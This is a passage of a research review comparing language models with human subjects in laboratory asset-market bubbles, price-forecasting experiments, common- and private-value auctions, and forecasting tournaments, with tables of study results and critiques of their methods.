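### Why people pay more than that

People produce bubbles in these markets even when they know all the rules. A trader who knows that a share is worth 14 may still have a good reason to pay 20 for it. If the price will either rise to 22 in the next round or fall to 14, buying beats holding cash when the probability of a rise is above 79%.

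A bubble couldn't form if all traders were rational and knew that everyone else was too. Nobody would pay more than 14 in the last round, so nobody would pay more than 14 in the round before, and so on back to the start. But a trader who doubts that the others will reason this way can try to sell to them before the price falls.

Other traders may not think about value at all. Saxena and colleagues explain that models of laboratory bubbles often assume that people use simple forecasting rules and switch to whichever has worked best recently. In a rising market, following the trend gives better forecasts than the fundamental value does, so more people follow the trend, which keeps the price rising.

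The design also lets traders afford high prices, because interest and dividends raise the cash per share from 25 at the start to about 155 just before the buyback.

### Six models and 19 human markets

Henning and colleagues ran three markets with each of six models from 2024 or earlier, and 19 markets with people (Caltech students and staff or online participants). The table shows the average squared difference between the price and 14, the square root of that average (a typical deviation), and the label the researchers gave each model.

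| Traders | Mean squared deviation | Typical deviation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.7 | Rational |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.9 | Rational |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 1.8 | Erratic |
| Mistral Large | 5.7 | 2.4 | Human |
| Grok-2 | 17.3 | 4.2 | Human |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | 5.1 | Human |
| People | 429.8 | 20.7 | |

Even with GPT-3.5, prices stayed much closer to 14 than they did in human markets. They kept rising and never crashed, which also happened in a few human markets. With Grok-2, there was a bubble and a crash. With Mistral Large, there was a small bubble, and then prices fell below 14. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, prices started well below 14 and recovered later. Prices below 14 are also mistakes, because any trader could have profited by buying shares at those prices and holding them to the end.

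Henning and colleagues conclude that language models are generally "textbook-rational", although they labelled only two of the six models that way. The conclusion is more accurate as a comparison with people, whose mispricing was far larger.

They also ran three mixed markets with all six models. The price stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third had a bubble with a lower peak than is typical of human markets. The traders finished with similar amounts of money, from an average of 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large. A trader who never bought or sold would have finished with about 674 on average, so almost all of this money came from interest, dividends and the buyback.

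GPT-4o kept the price close to 14 in its own markets but came second to last in the mixed markets, with 671. Mistral Large came first, despite the bubbles in its own markets. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but GPT-4o's ability to price the asset correctly gave it little advantage.

### Forecasting the price

In every round, Henning and colleagues' traders also forecast the price for the current round and for two, five and ten rounds later. A forecast within 2.5 of the actual price earned a small reward. On average, forecasts for the current round were too low by 0.04 for GPT-4o, 0.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.54 for people, while GPT-3.5's were too high by 2.41.

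This comparison favours the models, because a price that hardly moves is easy to forecast. It also allows forecasts that are too high to cancel out others that are too low. Henning and colleagues therefore ran three further tests of whether the forecasts were rational:

- A trader's errors should average zero. GPT-3.5 failed completely, with every copy biased at every horizon.
- An error in one round should not help predict the next error, since the trader could have used it to improve the forecast. GPT-3.5 did best here, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2 did worst.
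- High forecasts should not be too high more often than low ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, while most copies of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 failed.

No model did well on all three. The tests also favour erratic forecasters, because a trader counts as rational unless there is statistically significant evidence of a mistake, and large random errors make such evidence harder to find. This may help explain why GPT-3.5 came first on one of the tests.

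In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) used nearly the same market, with 14 models and 20 rounds, to test for extrapolation, which means expecting recent price changes to continue. When the price had risen by an extra 10% in the latest round, traders' forecasts were about 1.2% higher for the current round (regression coefficient 0.121) and 6.1% higher for ten rounds ahead (0.608).

Ouyang and Sui interpret the larger coefficient as a sign that the models aggressively extend short-term trends into long-term ones. But the 6.1% is the total change over ten rounds, so it is smaller per round than the 1.2%. The coefficient is already 0.392 for two rounds ahead, which suggests that traders expected the trend to continue briefly and then level off. The ten-round coefficient also falls from 0.608 to 0.438 after adjusting for differences between rounds and between simulations.

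Someone who relied on fundamental value would expect a price above 14 to fall, but expecting a further rise isn't necessarily a mistake, because other traders may soon push it higher. To show that the models extrapolated too much, Ouyang and Sui would need to compare how strongly the forecasts followed the price trend with how strongly actual prices did.

Evidence from real stocks avoids this problem, because a model's forecast can't affect a past price. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), a language model forecast a stock's next monthly return from its recent ones. The coefficient on the latest month's return was 0.394, so an extra 10 percentage points of return that month raised the forecast by about 4 points. Real stocks have far less momentum than that from one month to the next, so the model gave recent returns too much weight.

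### From forecasts to trades

Ouyang and Sui's traders mostly acted on their forecasts. The more a trader expected the price to rise, the more likely it was to submit more buy orders than sell orders. By contrast, a 2021 study of human investors found only a weak link between the returns they expected and the investments they held.

The reply format probably strengthens this link. The model writes its forecasts before its orders in the same reply, so the text it uses to produce the orders includes the forecasts. Human investors, by contrast, may form a view and never trade on it. The test also measures only whether a trader was mainly buying or selling, not whether the size of the trade suited the belief.

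Ouyang and Sui also report a disposition effect, the tendency to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost value. Traders can't change what they paid for a share, so it shouldn't affect whether they sell. But they were 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above the average price they had paid. The difference was 3.3 points after adjusting for the trader's forecasts, the round and the simulation.

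This difference is small, and part of it may be rational. Ouyang and Sui treat each trader's four starting shares as if they were bought at 14 each. A trader who has not bought more shares therefore has a "gain" whenever the price is above 14, which is exactly when shares are overpriced and worth selling. Separating a tendency to sell at a gain from rational selling would require comparing traders who face the same price but paid different amounts.

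### Two verdicts from one design

Ouyang and Sui describe their results as strikingly consistent with human behaviour, while Henning and colleagues found that models behave unlike people. The prices in the two studies are easier to reconcile. In Ouyang and Sui's markets with copies of a single model, the mean squared deviation ranged from 0.001 for DeepSeek V3 to 113.8 for Llama 3.1 70B. It was below 1 for six of the 14 models, and the highest value was about a quarter of the human figure in Henning and colleagues' experiment.

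Henning and colleagues compared the size of the mispricing with that in human markets, whereas Ouyang and Sui ran no human markets and looked for familiar patterns, such as extrapolation and prices that rise after a round with more bids than offers. A market can show these patterns and still have much smaller bubbles than human markets do.

Averaging across models also hides how much they differ. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o Mini together account for over 60% of the total squared deviation across the 14 models. Ouyang and Sui write that the behavioural patterns appear in all kinds of models, including those with little mispricing, but their tables give only pooled results.

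At least one of the most accurate markets, DeepSeek V3's, probably had little trading. Its traders' portfolios were nearly identical in value throughout. If they had traded much, random dividends would have made the buyers richer or poorer than the sellers. When no buyer and seller agree on a price, the program reports the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer, so the price can be accurate without anyone trading at it. Theory doesn't predict much trading among identical traders either, but such a market gives little information about how the model would respond to a mispriced stock.

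Differences in models and standards don't fully explain the gap between the two studies, because two models were tested in both. Their mean squared deviation was about 35 times as large in Ouyang and Sui's markets as in the other study, at 18.5 versus 0.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27.6 versus 0.79 for GPT-4o.

The prompts make this more puzzling, because the models did worse when they were told the stock's value. In the prompt printed in their appendix, Ouyang and Sui tell the model that the stock is worth exactly 14 at all times and that it should be rational. Henning and colleagues give the model the buyback price but leave it to work out the value in earlier rounds.

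Several other differences might be responsible. Henning and colleagues' prompt includes two warnings that anyone who pays more than 14 near the end may be left with shares worth 14, while the prompt that Ouyang and Sui print has none. Ouyang and Sui's prompt also shows only the last three rounds of prices, which could draw attention to the latest trend. Neither study tests these explanations, and chance may also play a part, since Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model. Until someone tests both prompts side by side, conclusions about either model apply only to that model with the prompt it was given.

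Newer versions didn't consistently price the stock better. Llama 3.3 70B had a deviation of 0.05, compared with 113.8 for Llama 3.1 70B, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 27.3, did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

More recent models can trade towards a value they can see. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) showed traders a fair value that jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. The price followed this value more closely as Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite replaced random traders. False commentary shared by all the traders reversed this effect.

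Models have more trouble when they must discover the price by trading. In Struski and colleagues' buyer and seller markets, where nobody saw a fair value, GPT-5.4 mini came closer to the theoretical outcome than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the fifth round, its traders realised 91% of the possible gains, compared with 67% and 72% for the larger models. But the mini's prices were still spread around the predicted price by 11.7%, compared with 3.5% for people.

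### Prompts that change the bubble

Ouyang and Sui used another language model to score the traders' written plans and insights for 20 kinds of reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the price was above 14, the scores for expecting to resell at a higher price and for following momentum were each about 0.2 higher. The traders often seemed to know that the stock was overpriced and buy it anyway. However, this analysis counts every price above 14 as a bubble, so it doesn't distinguish a price of 15 from 40.

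Ouyang and Sui then gave every trader in the market extra instructions that encouraged or discouraged each kind of reasoning. The table shows some of the results, with 16.96 as the baseline. They describe these figures as changes in the reasoning itself, but the figures must be market prices or something similar, since the reasoning scores only go up to 1 and the baseline is the same for every row.

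| Reasoning | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| "This time is different" | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following momentum | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating instead of using fundamental value | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Following the crowd | 17.06 | 16.46 |
| Selling winners and keeping losers | 15.22 | 16.45 |
| Fear of losses | 14.09 | 16.80 |

Instructions to follow the trend made bubbles larger, and instructions to focus on fundamental value made them smaller. This shows that the models can follow these instructions, but it is weaker evidence that they were making a particular mistake without them. For example, the instruction against momentum was to prioritise the constant fundamental value, which comes close to specifying what traders should pay.

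The largest reduction came when Ouyang and Sui encouraged a bias by telling traders to be more afraid of losses. The figure fell to 14.09, almost exactly the fundamental value. Traders who fear losses don't want to hold the stock when its price falls. A market can therefore reach the right price without its traders reasoning any better, and the same instruction could easily make them underprice a riskier asset.

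### When forecasts set the price

Saxena and colleagues removed trading altogether and tested forecasts alone, following a 2008 experiment by Cars Hommes and colleagues. Six forecasters each advise a pension fund over 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 and the interest rate is 5%, so its fundamental value is 3 / 0.05 = 60. The price in each period is

(average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05.

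If all six forecasters predict a price of 60, the price is 60, and if they all predict 100, it is 98.1. A shared forecast therefore almost comes true, whatever the asset is worth. There is a slight pull towards 60, but forecasters who expect a strong upward trend can easily outweigh it.

Forecasters earn up to 1,300 points per period for accuracy, and nothing if they are wrong by 7 or more. A forecaster who is right about the asset's value can therefore earn nothing when everyone else is wrong. If five forecasters keep saying 100 and one says 60, the price is about 92. The lone forecaster is off by 32 and the others by about 8, so none of them earns anything, but the others need only a small adjustment to get back within range. There is also no buyback to bring the price down at the end. The only limit is a cap of 1,000 on forecasts, which forecasters learn about when they try to exceed it.

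Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each in markets with six copies of itself. They counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Biased forecasters are those whose forecasts differed systematically from actual prices. The table shows results for humans and nine of the models.

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average price | Average peak | Biased forecasters |
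|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 204 | 790 | 69% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 430 | 913 | 83% |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 425 | 954 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 255 | 919 | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 187 | 428 | 40% |
| o3 | 100% | 145 | 810 | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 76 | 95 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 60 | 66 | 81% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | 61 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 60 | 60 | 0% |

Five models formed bubbles, and three (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash) kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven formed no bubbles, but at least 79% of their forecasters were biased. The absence of a bubble therefore does not by itself show that a model understands what the asset is worth.

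Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability that also make bold forecasts. Weak models extend a trend in a straight line, if at all, and the pull towards 60 stops the trend. Stronger models can fit an accelerating curve, and the strongest calculate the fundamental value instead.

An experiment with Qwen3-14B supports part of this explanation. The model formed bubbles in all 20 runs with its reasoning mode on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. When the researchers told the model with reasoning off to look for curves and accelerating trends, bubbles appeared in 52% of runs. Reasoning greatly helped models on the earlier problems with stated likelihoods, but here it helped the model find a more aggressive way to extrapolate.

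OpenAI's o3 is harder to explain. It formed bubbles in every run, yet few of its forecasters were biased, and only 17% of its bubbles passed the researchers' test for speculation. The test checks whether the price's distance above 60 grows by more than 5% per period, the most that rational expectations allow. o3's bubbles took only about eight periods to peak, at an average price of 810. At 5% growth, the price would have had to start above 500 to get there, but the instructions said that early prices would probably be below 100. The bubbles must therefore have grown much faster than 5% at some point. The test uses only the periods before the rise first slows, which leaves little data when a bubble forms in a few large jumps.

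An earlier study of such markets, *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025), also included negative feedback, where higher forecasts lower the price. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved differently under the two kinds of feedback. This is only modest evidence that they learned from prices, because the prompt specified which kind of market they were in.

### When different models forecast together

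Repeated runs of a market with six copies of one model nearly always turned out the same way, but the results of mixed markets varied. Saxena and colleagues ran the same market of six different models 50 times. When trading only with copies of themselves, two of these models always formed bubbles, two kept prices close to 60, and two did neither. In the mixed market, bubbles formed in 52% of the runs, and in 12% of them most of the volatility came in the second half, after a fairly calm start.

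GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which had priced the asset correctly, must have helped to create these bubbles. If they had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have gone above about 657 even if the other four models had forecast the maximum of 1,000, but actual prices went well above 657.

This change of forecast is rational, because a forecast of 60 is correct when everyone else also forecasts 60 but not when the others are following a trend. To study the change more closely, Saxena and colleagues put one GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models started with forecasts near 60 and switched to following the trend once those forecasts were no longer profitable.

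| Sixth forecaster | Its earnings per period | Earnings of each Qwen3-14B | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash soon began to estimate the others' forecasts, work out the resulting price, and base its own forecast on that. It made bubbles somewhat sharper than in markets with six copies of Qwen3-14B, where they took 6.6 periods to peak and 8.6 to fall by half. GPT-5 Mini changed its approach more gradually, at first mixing the trend with the fundamental value. This slowed the bubbles, but GPT-5 Mini earned less than the simpler models around it.

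Gemini 3 Flash predicted the simpler models well. Saxena and colleagues describe this as exploiting them, but it didn't take money from them, since each forecaster earns points only for its own accuracy. The Qwen forecasters earned slightly less alongside Gemini 3 Flash than alongside GPT-5 Mini, probably because sharper bubbles are harder to forecast. Gemini 3 Flash itself earned far fewer than the 1,300 points that perfect forecasts would have earned.

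The result still complements those from Galanis's prediction markets, where models struggled to infer what information others had. Gemini 3 Flash had an easier task, because it saw the effect of the others' forecasts in every period and didn't need to infer why they made them. It could learn from the pattern of prices that the others would keep following the trend.

### Do the models recognise the experiment?

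A model that has memorized one of these famous experiments from its training data could imitate the human participants. It could also reproduce the fundamental value from a published paper, which would make it look more rational than it is.

Saxena and colleagues tested whether the models recognised the experiment by showing each one the instructions and asking which experiment they came from, what it had found and how high the bubbles went. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash identified the paper and its main result. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the result but not the paper. The other ten models showed no sign of recognising the experiment. No model gave the bubbles' actual peak of almost 1,000; most guesses were between 100 and 300.

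Some models also used this knowledge while forecasting. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which was not in its prompt. o3 used the word "laboratory" in 311 of its 1,800 explanations, usually when it was looking for a way to earn more.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that recall did not drive their main results, because the models that recognised the experiment mostly did not copy the human bubbles. That is good evidence against imitation, but recall may still have helped models find the right price. All three models that stayed at or near 60 knew the experiment's main result, and none of the ten that showed no recognition stayed that close. However, these three are also among the more capable models tested, and the right price is easy to calculate (3 divided by 0.05), so they may not have needed recall.

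The evidence against recall is better for the models that did form bubbles. Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results overall and didn't recognise the experiment. The model in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* was given only a list of returns, without company names or dates, and still extrapolated. This suggests a general tendency to follow trends, which the model may well have learned from what people write about markets.

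Ouyang and Sui did not test whether their models recognised the experiment. They give three reasons to think the models weren't just repeating what they had read, but none is strong evidence: bubbles arise from many traders interacting, the traders respond to changes in the prompt, and different models behave differently. Twenty traders who each imitated a typical human investor would also produce a bubble together and respond to changes in the prompt, and models trained on different text would imitate people differently.

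A better test would change the dividend and interest rate so that the asset has a different value, and replace the stock with something unfamiliar. A model that calculates the value should still find it, while one that relies on memory should do worse. In the original market, the buyback price also equals the fundamental value, so a model can settle on 14 just by repeating a number in its prompt. With a buyback price of 20, the value would rise gradually from about 15.4 in the first of 30 rounds to 20, and only a trader who understood why would price the stock correctly throughout.

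## Bidding in auctions

In the asset markets above, every trader could calculate the fundamental value, but bidders in a sealed-bid auction may have only a rough estimate of what the object is worth. Some auctions don't test belief updating, because the best bid doesn't depend on what other bidders know. Others require bidders to work out what they would learn from winning.

Language models from 2024 make mistakes in both types of auction. Newer models bid almost perfectly when they know what the object is worth to them, but there is much less evidence that they update correctly on winning.

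### Which auctions require a belief

With private values, each bidder knows what the object is worth to them. Suppose it is worth 30 to one bidder in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidding 25 instead of 30 matters only if the highest rival bid is between 25 and 30, and then the bidder misses a profit. Bidding 35 matters only if the highest rival bid is between 30 and 35, and then the bidder pays more than the object is worth to them. Bidding 30 is therefore best whatever the rivals do, so the bidder needs no beliefs about them.

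In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid and makes a profit only if it is less than the object is worth to them. The best bid depends on what rivals are likely to bid. If there are three bidders who care only about average profit, and their values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum, then in equilibrium each bids two thirds of their value. These bidders need beliefs about their rivals, but they learn nothing new about the object by winning.

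*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) explains that when an object has the same unknown value to every bidder, like the oil in a field, winning is evidence that it is worth less than the winner estimated, because the highest estimate usually wins. Bidders have to allow for this before they know whether they have won, whereas a trader in a prediction market sees a price before drawing conclusions from it.

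### The winner's curse in numbers

Suppose five bidders each have an estimate that is equally likely to be anywhere from 12 below the true value to 12 above it. On average, the five estimates divide this range into six equal parts of 4, so the highest is 8 above the true value (12 × 4/6) and the second-highest is 4 above it. With n bidders and errors of up to ε, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

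ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1).

If everyone bids their estimate of the item's value, the winner loses 8 on average in a first-price auction and 4 in a second-price auction. Each bidder's estimate is right on average, but the highest bidder wins, and the highest estimate is on average too high.

The equilibrium bid in the first-price auction is 12 below the estimate, provided the estimate isn't near the limits of what the object could be worth. Of this discount, 8 allows for the winner's curse and 4 is profit. In the second-price auction, the right discount is 7.2, all of which allows for the winner's curse. It is slightly less than 8 because a small change in a bid affects the outcome only when the highest rival bid is about the same, which means another bidder made a similar estimate.

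A second-price auction is therefore the cleaner test of updating, but it needs more than three bidders. With three, the second-highest estimate is right on average, so bidders who ignore the winner's curse break even.

### Losses with language model bidders

In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran second-price auctions with two to six GPT-4 bidders, each with an estimate within 20 of a common value. With more bidders, the winner's median profit fell and was more often negative.

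A 2026 revision of the paper reports results for GPT-4o with up to seven bidders and under both payment rules. The table compares the winner's average profit with the profit the formula gives if everyone bids their estimate.

| Bidders | First-price, bidding the estimate | First-price, GPT-4o | Second-price, bidding the estimate | Second-price, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −12.0 | −2.54 | −4.0 | +1.30 |
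| 5 | −13.3 | −4.40 | −6.7 | +0.07 |
| 6 | −14.3 | −5.46 | −8.6 | −2.82 |
| 7 | −15.0 | −5.55 | −10.0 | −2.83 |

GPT-4o bid less than its estimates. In the first-price auctions, the winning bid was about 9 below the expected highest estimate, whatever the number of bidders. This discount was too small to break even, and with seven bidders none of the winners made a profit. Keeping the discount constant isn't a mistake in itself, because in theory bidders in larger auctions should allow more for the winner's curse but take a smaller profit margin.

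People show a similar pattern. Shah and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin in which winners lost about $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. For both people and GPT-4o, the loss with seven bidders was about 2.2 times the loss with four. The amounts aren't comparable because the experiments used different scales.

Bidders may also have lost money by ignoring the range of possible values, which they had been told. In the 2025 version the range was 20 to 79, so a bidder with an estimate of 99 could be certain that the object was worth 79. A bidder who ignored the range would overpay even after accounting for the winner's curse, and average profits don't show how much each mistake contributed to the losses.

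*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports that in common-value auctions, ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid too aggressively when their estimates were high, despite some discounting, and adjusted little for the chance that low estimates were too low. This pattern fits neglect of the range. Failing to account for what winning implies about an estimate would explain only the aggressive bids.

### Other reasons for a wrong bid

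Comparing private-value with common-value auctions helps to separate the possible causes. The table shows how each would affect bids under second-price rules.

| Cause | Private value | Common value |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to update on winning | No effect | Too high |
| Risk aversion | No effect | Lower, because the value is uncertain |
| Bidding as in a first-price auction | Too low | Lower, which can hide the winner's curse |
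| Recalling the textbook rule "bid your value" | Correct | Too high |

In Shah and colleagues' 2025 auctions with private values, the models made mistakes unrelated to the winner's curse. In the second-price format, 66% of bids were below the bidder's value, 22% were equal to it and 12% were above it. People tend to overbid instead. In a 1993 experiment with five bidders, 67% of human bids were too high and 27% were about right.

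Shah and colleagues suggest that the low bids reflect loss aversion. But someone who bids their value in this auction can't lose money, so loss aversion would explain the low bids only if the model misunderstood the rule.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found a better explanation by changing the payment rule. GPT-4o bid an average of 82% of its value in first-price auctions, 88% in second-price auctions and 88% in third-price auctions, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. In theory, it should have bid about 67%, 100% and more than 100%, respectively. The model seems to have used the same strategy under all three rules, as in this typical plan: "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win."

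The same habit of bidding slightly below value could account for GPT-4o's apparent risk aversion. Shah and colleagues suggest risk aversion as a possible explanation for their models' high bids in first-price auctions, where risk-averse bidders bid more than two thirds of their value to improve their chances of winning. The habit would explain both GPT-4o's high bids in those auctions and its low bids in second-price auctions, which risk aversion can't explain.

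Few of the models seem to have misread the rule. More often, they failed to draw the right conclusion from it. In the standard second-price auctions, Claude 3.5 Haiku called the auction "first-price" in 19% of its plans, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B never did.

Zhu and colleagues tested this by changing the prompt. Without any help, the four models' bids were an average of $3.20 away from their values, which ranged from $0 to $49. Here is how the error changed with different additions:

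- It fell to $1.95 when the prompt explained that a bid determines whether you win, not what you pay.
- It fell to $1.29 when the prompt set out what happens after a win and after a loss.
- It rose to $3.93, from $3.16 in a comparable baseline, when the prompt told models to think about what rivals would bid.
- It rose to $4.71 when the prompt told models to be risk-averse.

Models also did better when they watched a rising price and decided at each step whether to stay in. GPT-4o's average shortfall fell from $3.3 to $0.5, although the rising price gave it no new information about the object or rival bidders. Neither a lack of evidence nor a wrong belief about the object's value therefore caused the original mistake.

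Changing the prompt's language made no qualitative difference in Shah and colleagues' private-value auctions. But in common-value auctions with human bidders, Fu, Grant and colleagues (*The impact of language on decision-making*) found a smaller winner's curse among 357 native Mandarin speakers when they used English. Running common-value auctions with models in several languages would make the comparison fairer.

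GPT-4o's habit of bidding 12% below its estimate makes the winner's curse results harder to interpret, because bidding low reduces losses even if the bidder has not considered what winning implies about the item's value. Its small profit in second-price auctions with four bidders is therefore poor evidence that it updated correctly.

GPT-5-mini doesn't have this habit. In the revised version of Shah and colleagues' paper, 99% of its bids in second-price auctions with independent private values were within 2% of the right amount, but it still made errors with common values. Its accuracy with private values rules out a general misunderstanding of the payment rule. The model may have tried to update and failed, or it may have just applied a familiar rule in the wrong setting, and these results can't distinguish the two. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also bid close to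 their private values, but didn't test them with a common value.

### Overbidding when the odds are known

A model can also bid too much even when it is told each bid's chance of winning. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six small reasoning models the value of an object and five or seven possible bids, each with its chance of winning. The winner paid its own bid, so the model only had to multiply each chance by the profit from winning at that bid. If the object is worth 100, a bid of 60 with a 50% chance of winning has an expected profit of 20, while a bid of 80 with an 80% chance has an expected profit of 16.

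When Khaleti and colleagues stopped the models after 768 tokens of reasoning, wrong answers lost them 7–17% of the profit that a calculator's bids would have earned in auctions based on eBay prices. The models rarely made arithmetic errors. They often ranked the best bid first in their reasoning but then chose another, and their wrong choices tended toward the highest bid available.

Most of this loss disappeared when the models could reason for longer. With up to 4,096 tokens, five of the models closed 91–100% of the gap between their results without reasoning and the calculator's. High bids from a model with a tight token limit are therefore weak evidence that it holds a wrong belief.

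Weaker models sometimes make even simpler mistakes. In *Cattle Trade* (2026), a game of bidding, bluffing and bargaining, they bid more money than they had and raised their own bids. Simple programs and the best models avoided both errors. According to the paper, misreading numbers or losing track of the game may explain some of the overbidding.

### Separating updating from a remembered rule

A model might avoid the winner's curse because it remembers the advice to bid low, not because it updates correctly. Researchers can test which explanation is right with an auction that Christopher Avery and John Kagel tested on people in 1997, in which some bidders should bid more than their first estimate.

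Two bidders each see a number between 1 and 4, and the object is worth the sum of the two. A bidder who sees x and ignores what winning implies about the other number expects that number to be 2.5, so they bid x + 2.5. In the symmetric equilibrium of the second-price auction, each bidder who sees x bids 2x, because a small change in their bid affects the outcome only when the other bidder has a similar number. The last column uses the formula for experienced human bidders that *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports from the experiment.

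| Number seen | Bid that ignores winning | Equilibrium bid | Experienced people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 7.4 |

Each extra point on a bidder's number should raise the bid by 2. A bidder who ignores what winning implies would raise it by 1, and people raised it by only 1.34. A model that had just learned to subtract a fixed amount would also raise its bid by 1, and a model that bid a fixed percentage less would raise it by even less. Of the auctions described here, this one would therefore be the best test of whether a language model updates on winning.

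Researchers can also measure the relevant skills separately. Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2015) gave people card tasks that tested Bayesian updating and reasoning without probabilities, then had them bid in a common-value auction with a falling price. Both skills helped people correct for the winner's curse. With language models, researchers could also tell the model that its bid has won and ask what the object is now worth. A model that answers correctly but still bids too much can make the update but has trouble applying it when bidding.

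### Repeated auctions and mixed bidders

GPT-4o didn't bid closer to equilibrium with experience in auctions with private values. It played 15 rounds and could see its past bids and profits. In first-price auctions, its average deviation from the equilibrium bid was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five. In second-price auctions, the deviation rose from 12.8% to 14.5%, a difference that could easily be chance.

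Private-value auctions provide little feedback on low bids, because a bidder who loses the auction misses a profit but loses no money. Common-value auctions provide clearer feedback, since a winner who overpays sees the loss. In *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, feedback from earlier auctions reduced the winner's curse. But a model could achieve this by bidding less each time it loses money, without understanding that winning suggests it overestimated the item's value.

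Models can also be slow to adapt when conditions change. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) changed preferences partway through a series of auctions and found that models revised their bids too little. Some bid at cost, leaving themselves no profit, or gave up. In Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub's *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), language models handled a new environment better than a simple learning algorithm did. This may be partly because they needed less trial and error, since they also traded more than the algorithm in the early rounds.

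Repeated auctions are harder to interpret because bidders may have reasons to bid against their beliefs. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* studied models that decided when to accept a platform's payment offers. When there were few bidders, the models got better prices than they would have under competition, without communicating. This advantage disappeared as the number of bidders increased. It would have been wrong to treat each decision as an honest sign of what the model thought the deal was worth.

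Results also depend on the opponents. AucArena, a test from 2023, found large differences between models in auctions with rising prices, but *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* points out that the test's only opponent was a program with a fixed rule. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* mixed language models with simulated human bidders and with programs that made equilibrium bids. It found that equilibrium bids may not be the best response when models bid aggressively.

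Aggressive rivals can hurt a careful bidder even when its bid is the right one. In the five-bidder example, suppose four rivals bid their raw estimates in a first-price auction and the fifth bids 12 below its own estimate. The fifth bidder never loses money, but it wins only about one auction in 160, compared with one in five if everyone used the same discount.

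## Calibration in forecasting tournaments

In the experiments above, researchers designed the uncertainty and could usually work out the right answer. Forecasting tournaments score predictions about real events, such as elections or a company's quarterly sales, against the outcomes.

By late 2026, the best AI systems in these tournaments were about as accurate as top human forecasters. These systems search for news and often combine forecasts from several models. Models that see only the question do little better than always forecasting the base rate, the share of questions that resolve Yes. When systems can see a market price, most would score higher by copying it.

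### Keeping the answer out of the test

The safest way to stop a model from looking up the answer is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. The benchmarks ForecastBench and Prophet Arena and the forecasting platform Metaculus all do this. But results can take months, and nobody can repeat the test later under the same conditions because the web keeps changing. Models can also copy other people's forecasts, so Metaculus hides its human experts' forecasts from the bots.

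The alternative is to replay old questions as if it were an earlier date. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the answer can leak into such a test. A search can return pages written after the event, and the model's training data may include the outcome. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the second problem. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus summary of research up to May, cites a 52% gap in Brier score when models are given only that instruction. It also describes a system that seemed to beat the human crowd on 177 old questions, with a score of 0.0934 against 0.0952, but did not in an informal check on other questions.

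To keep search results from revealing outcomes, Ye and colleagues gave models a frozen archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments and let them retrieve only text written before a chosen date. To keep training data from revealing outcomes, they used models older than the events. Access to the archive still improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. On 216 Polymarket questions, Qwen3-32B's score improved from 0.234 to 0.179, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

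However, Ye and colleagues used the outcomes to choose the questions. A language model rated how well the Reddit archive covered each market, adding points for evidence that supported the actual outcome and subtracting them for evidence against it. The researchers kept only markets with strong coverage, which probably removed many questions on which Reddit was misleading. Forecasters can't filter questions this way in advance, so searching Reddit would probably help them less.

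### ForecastBench

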